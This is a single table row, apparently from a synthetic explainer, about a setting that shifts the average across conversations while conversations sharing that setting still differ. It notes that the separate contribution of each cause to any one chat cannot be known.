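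| A setting changes the average, and conversations with the same setting also stay different from one another | Systematic cause plus a lasting random difference | How much each contributed to any one chat |
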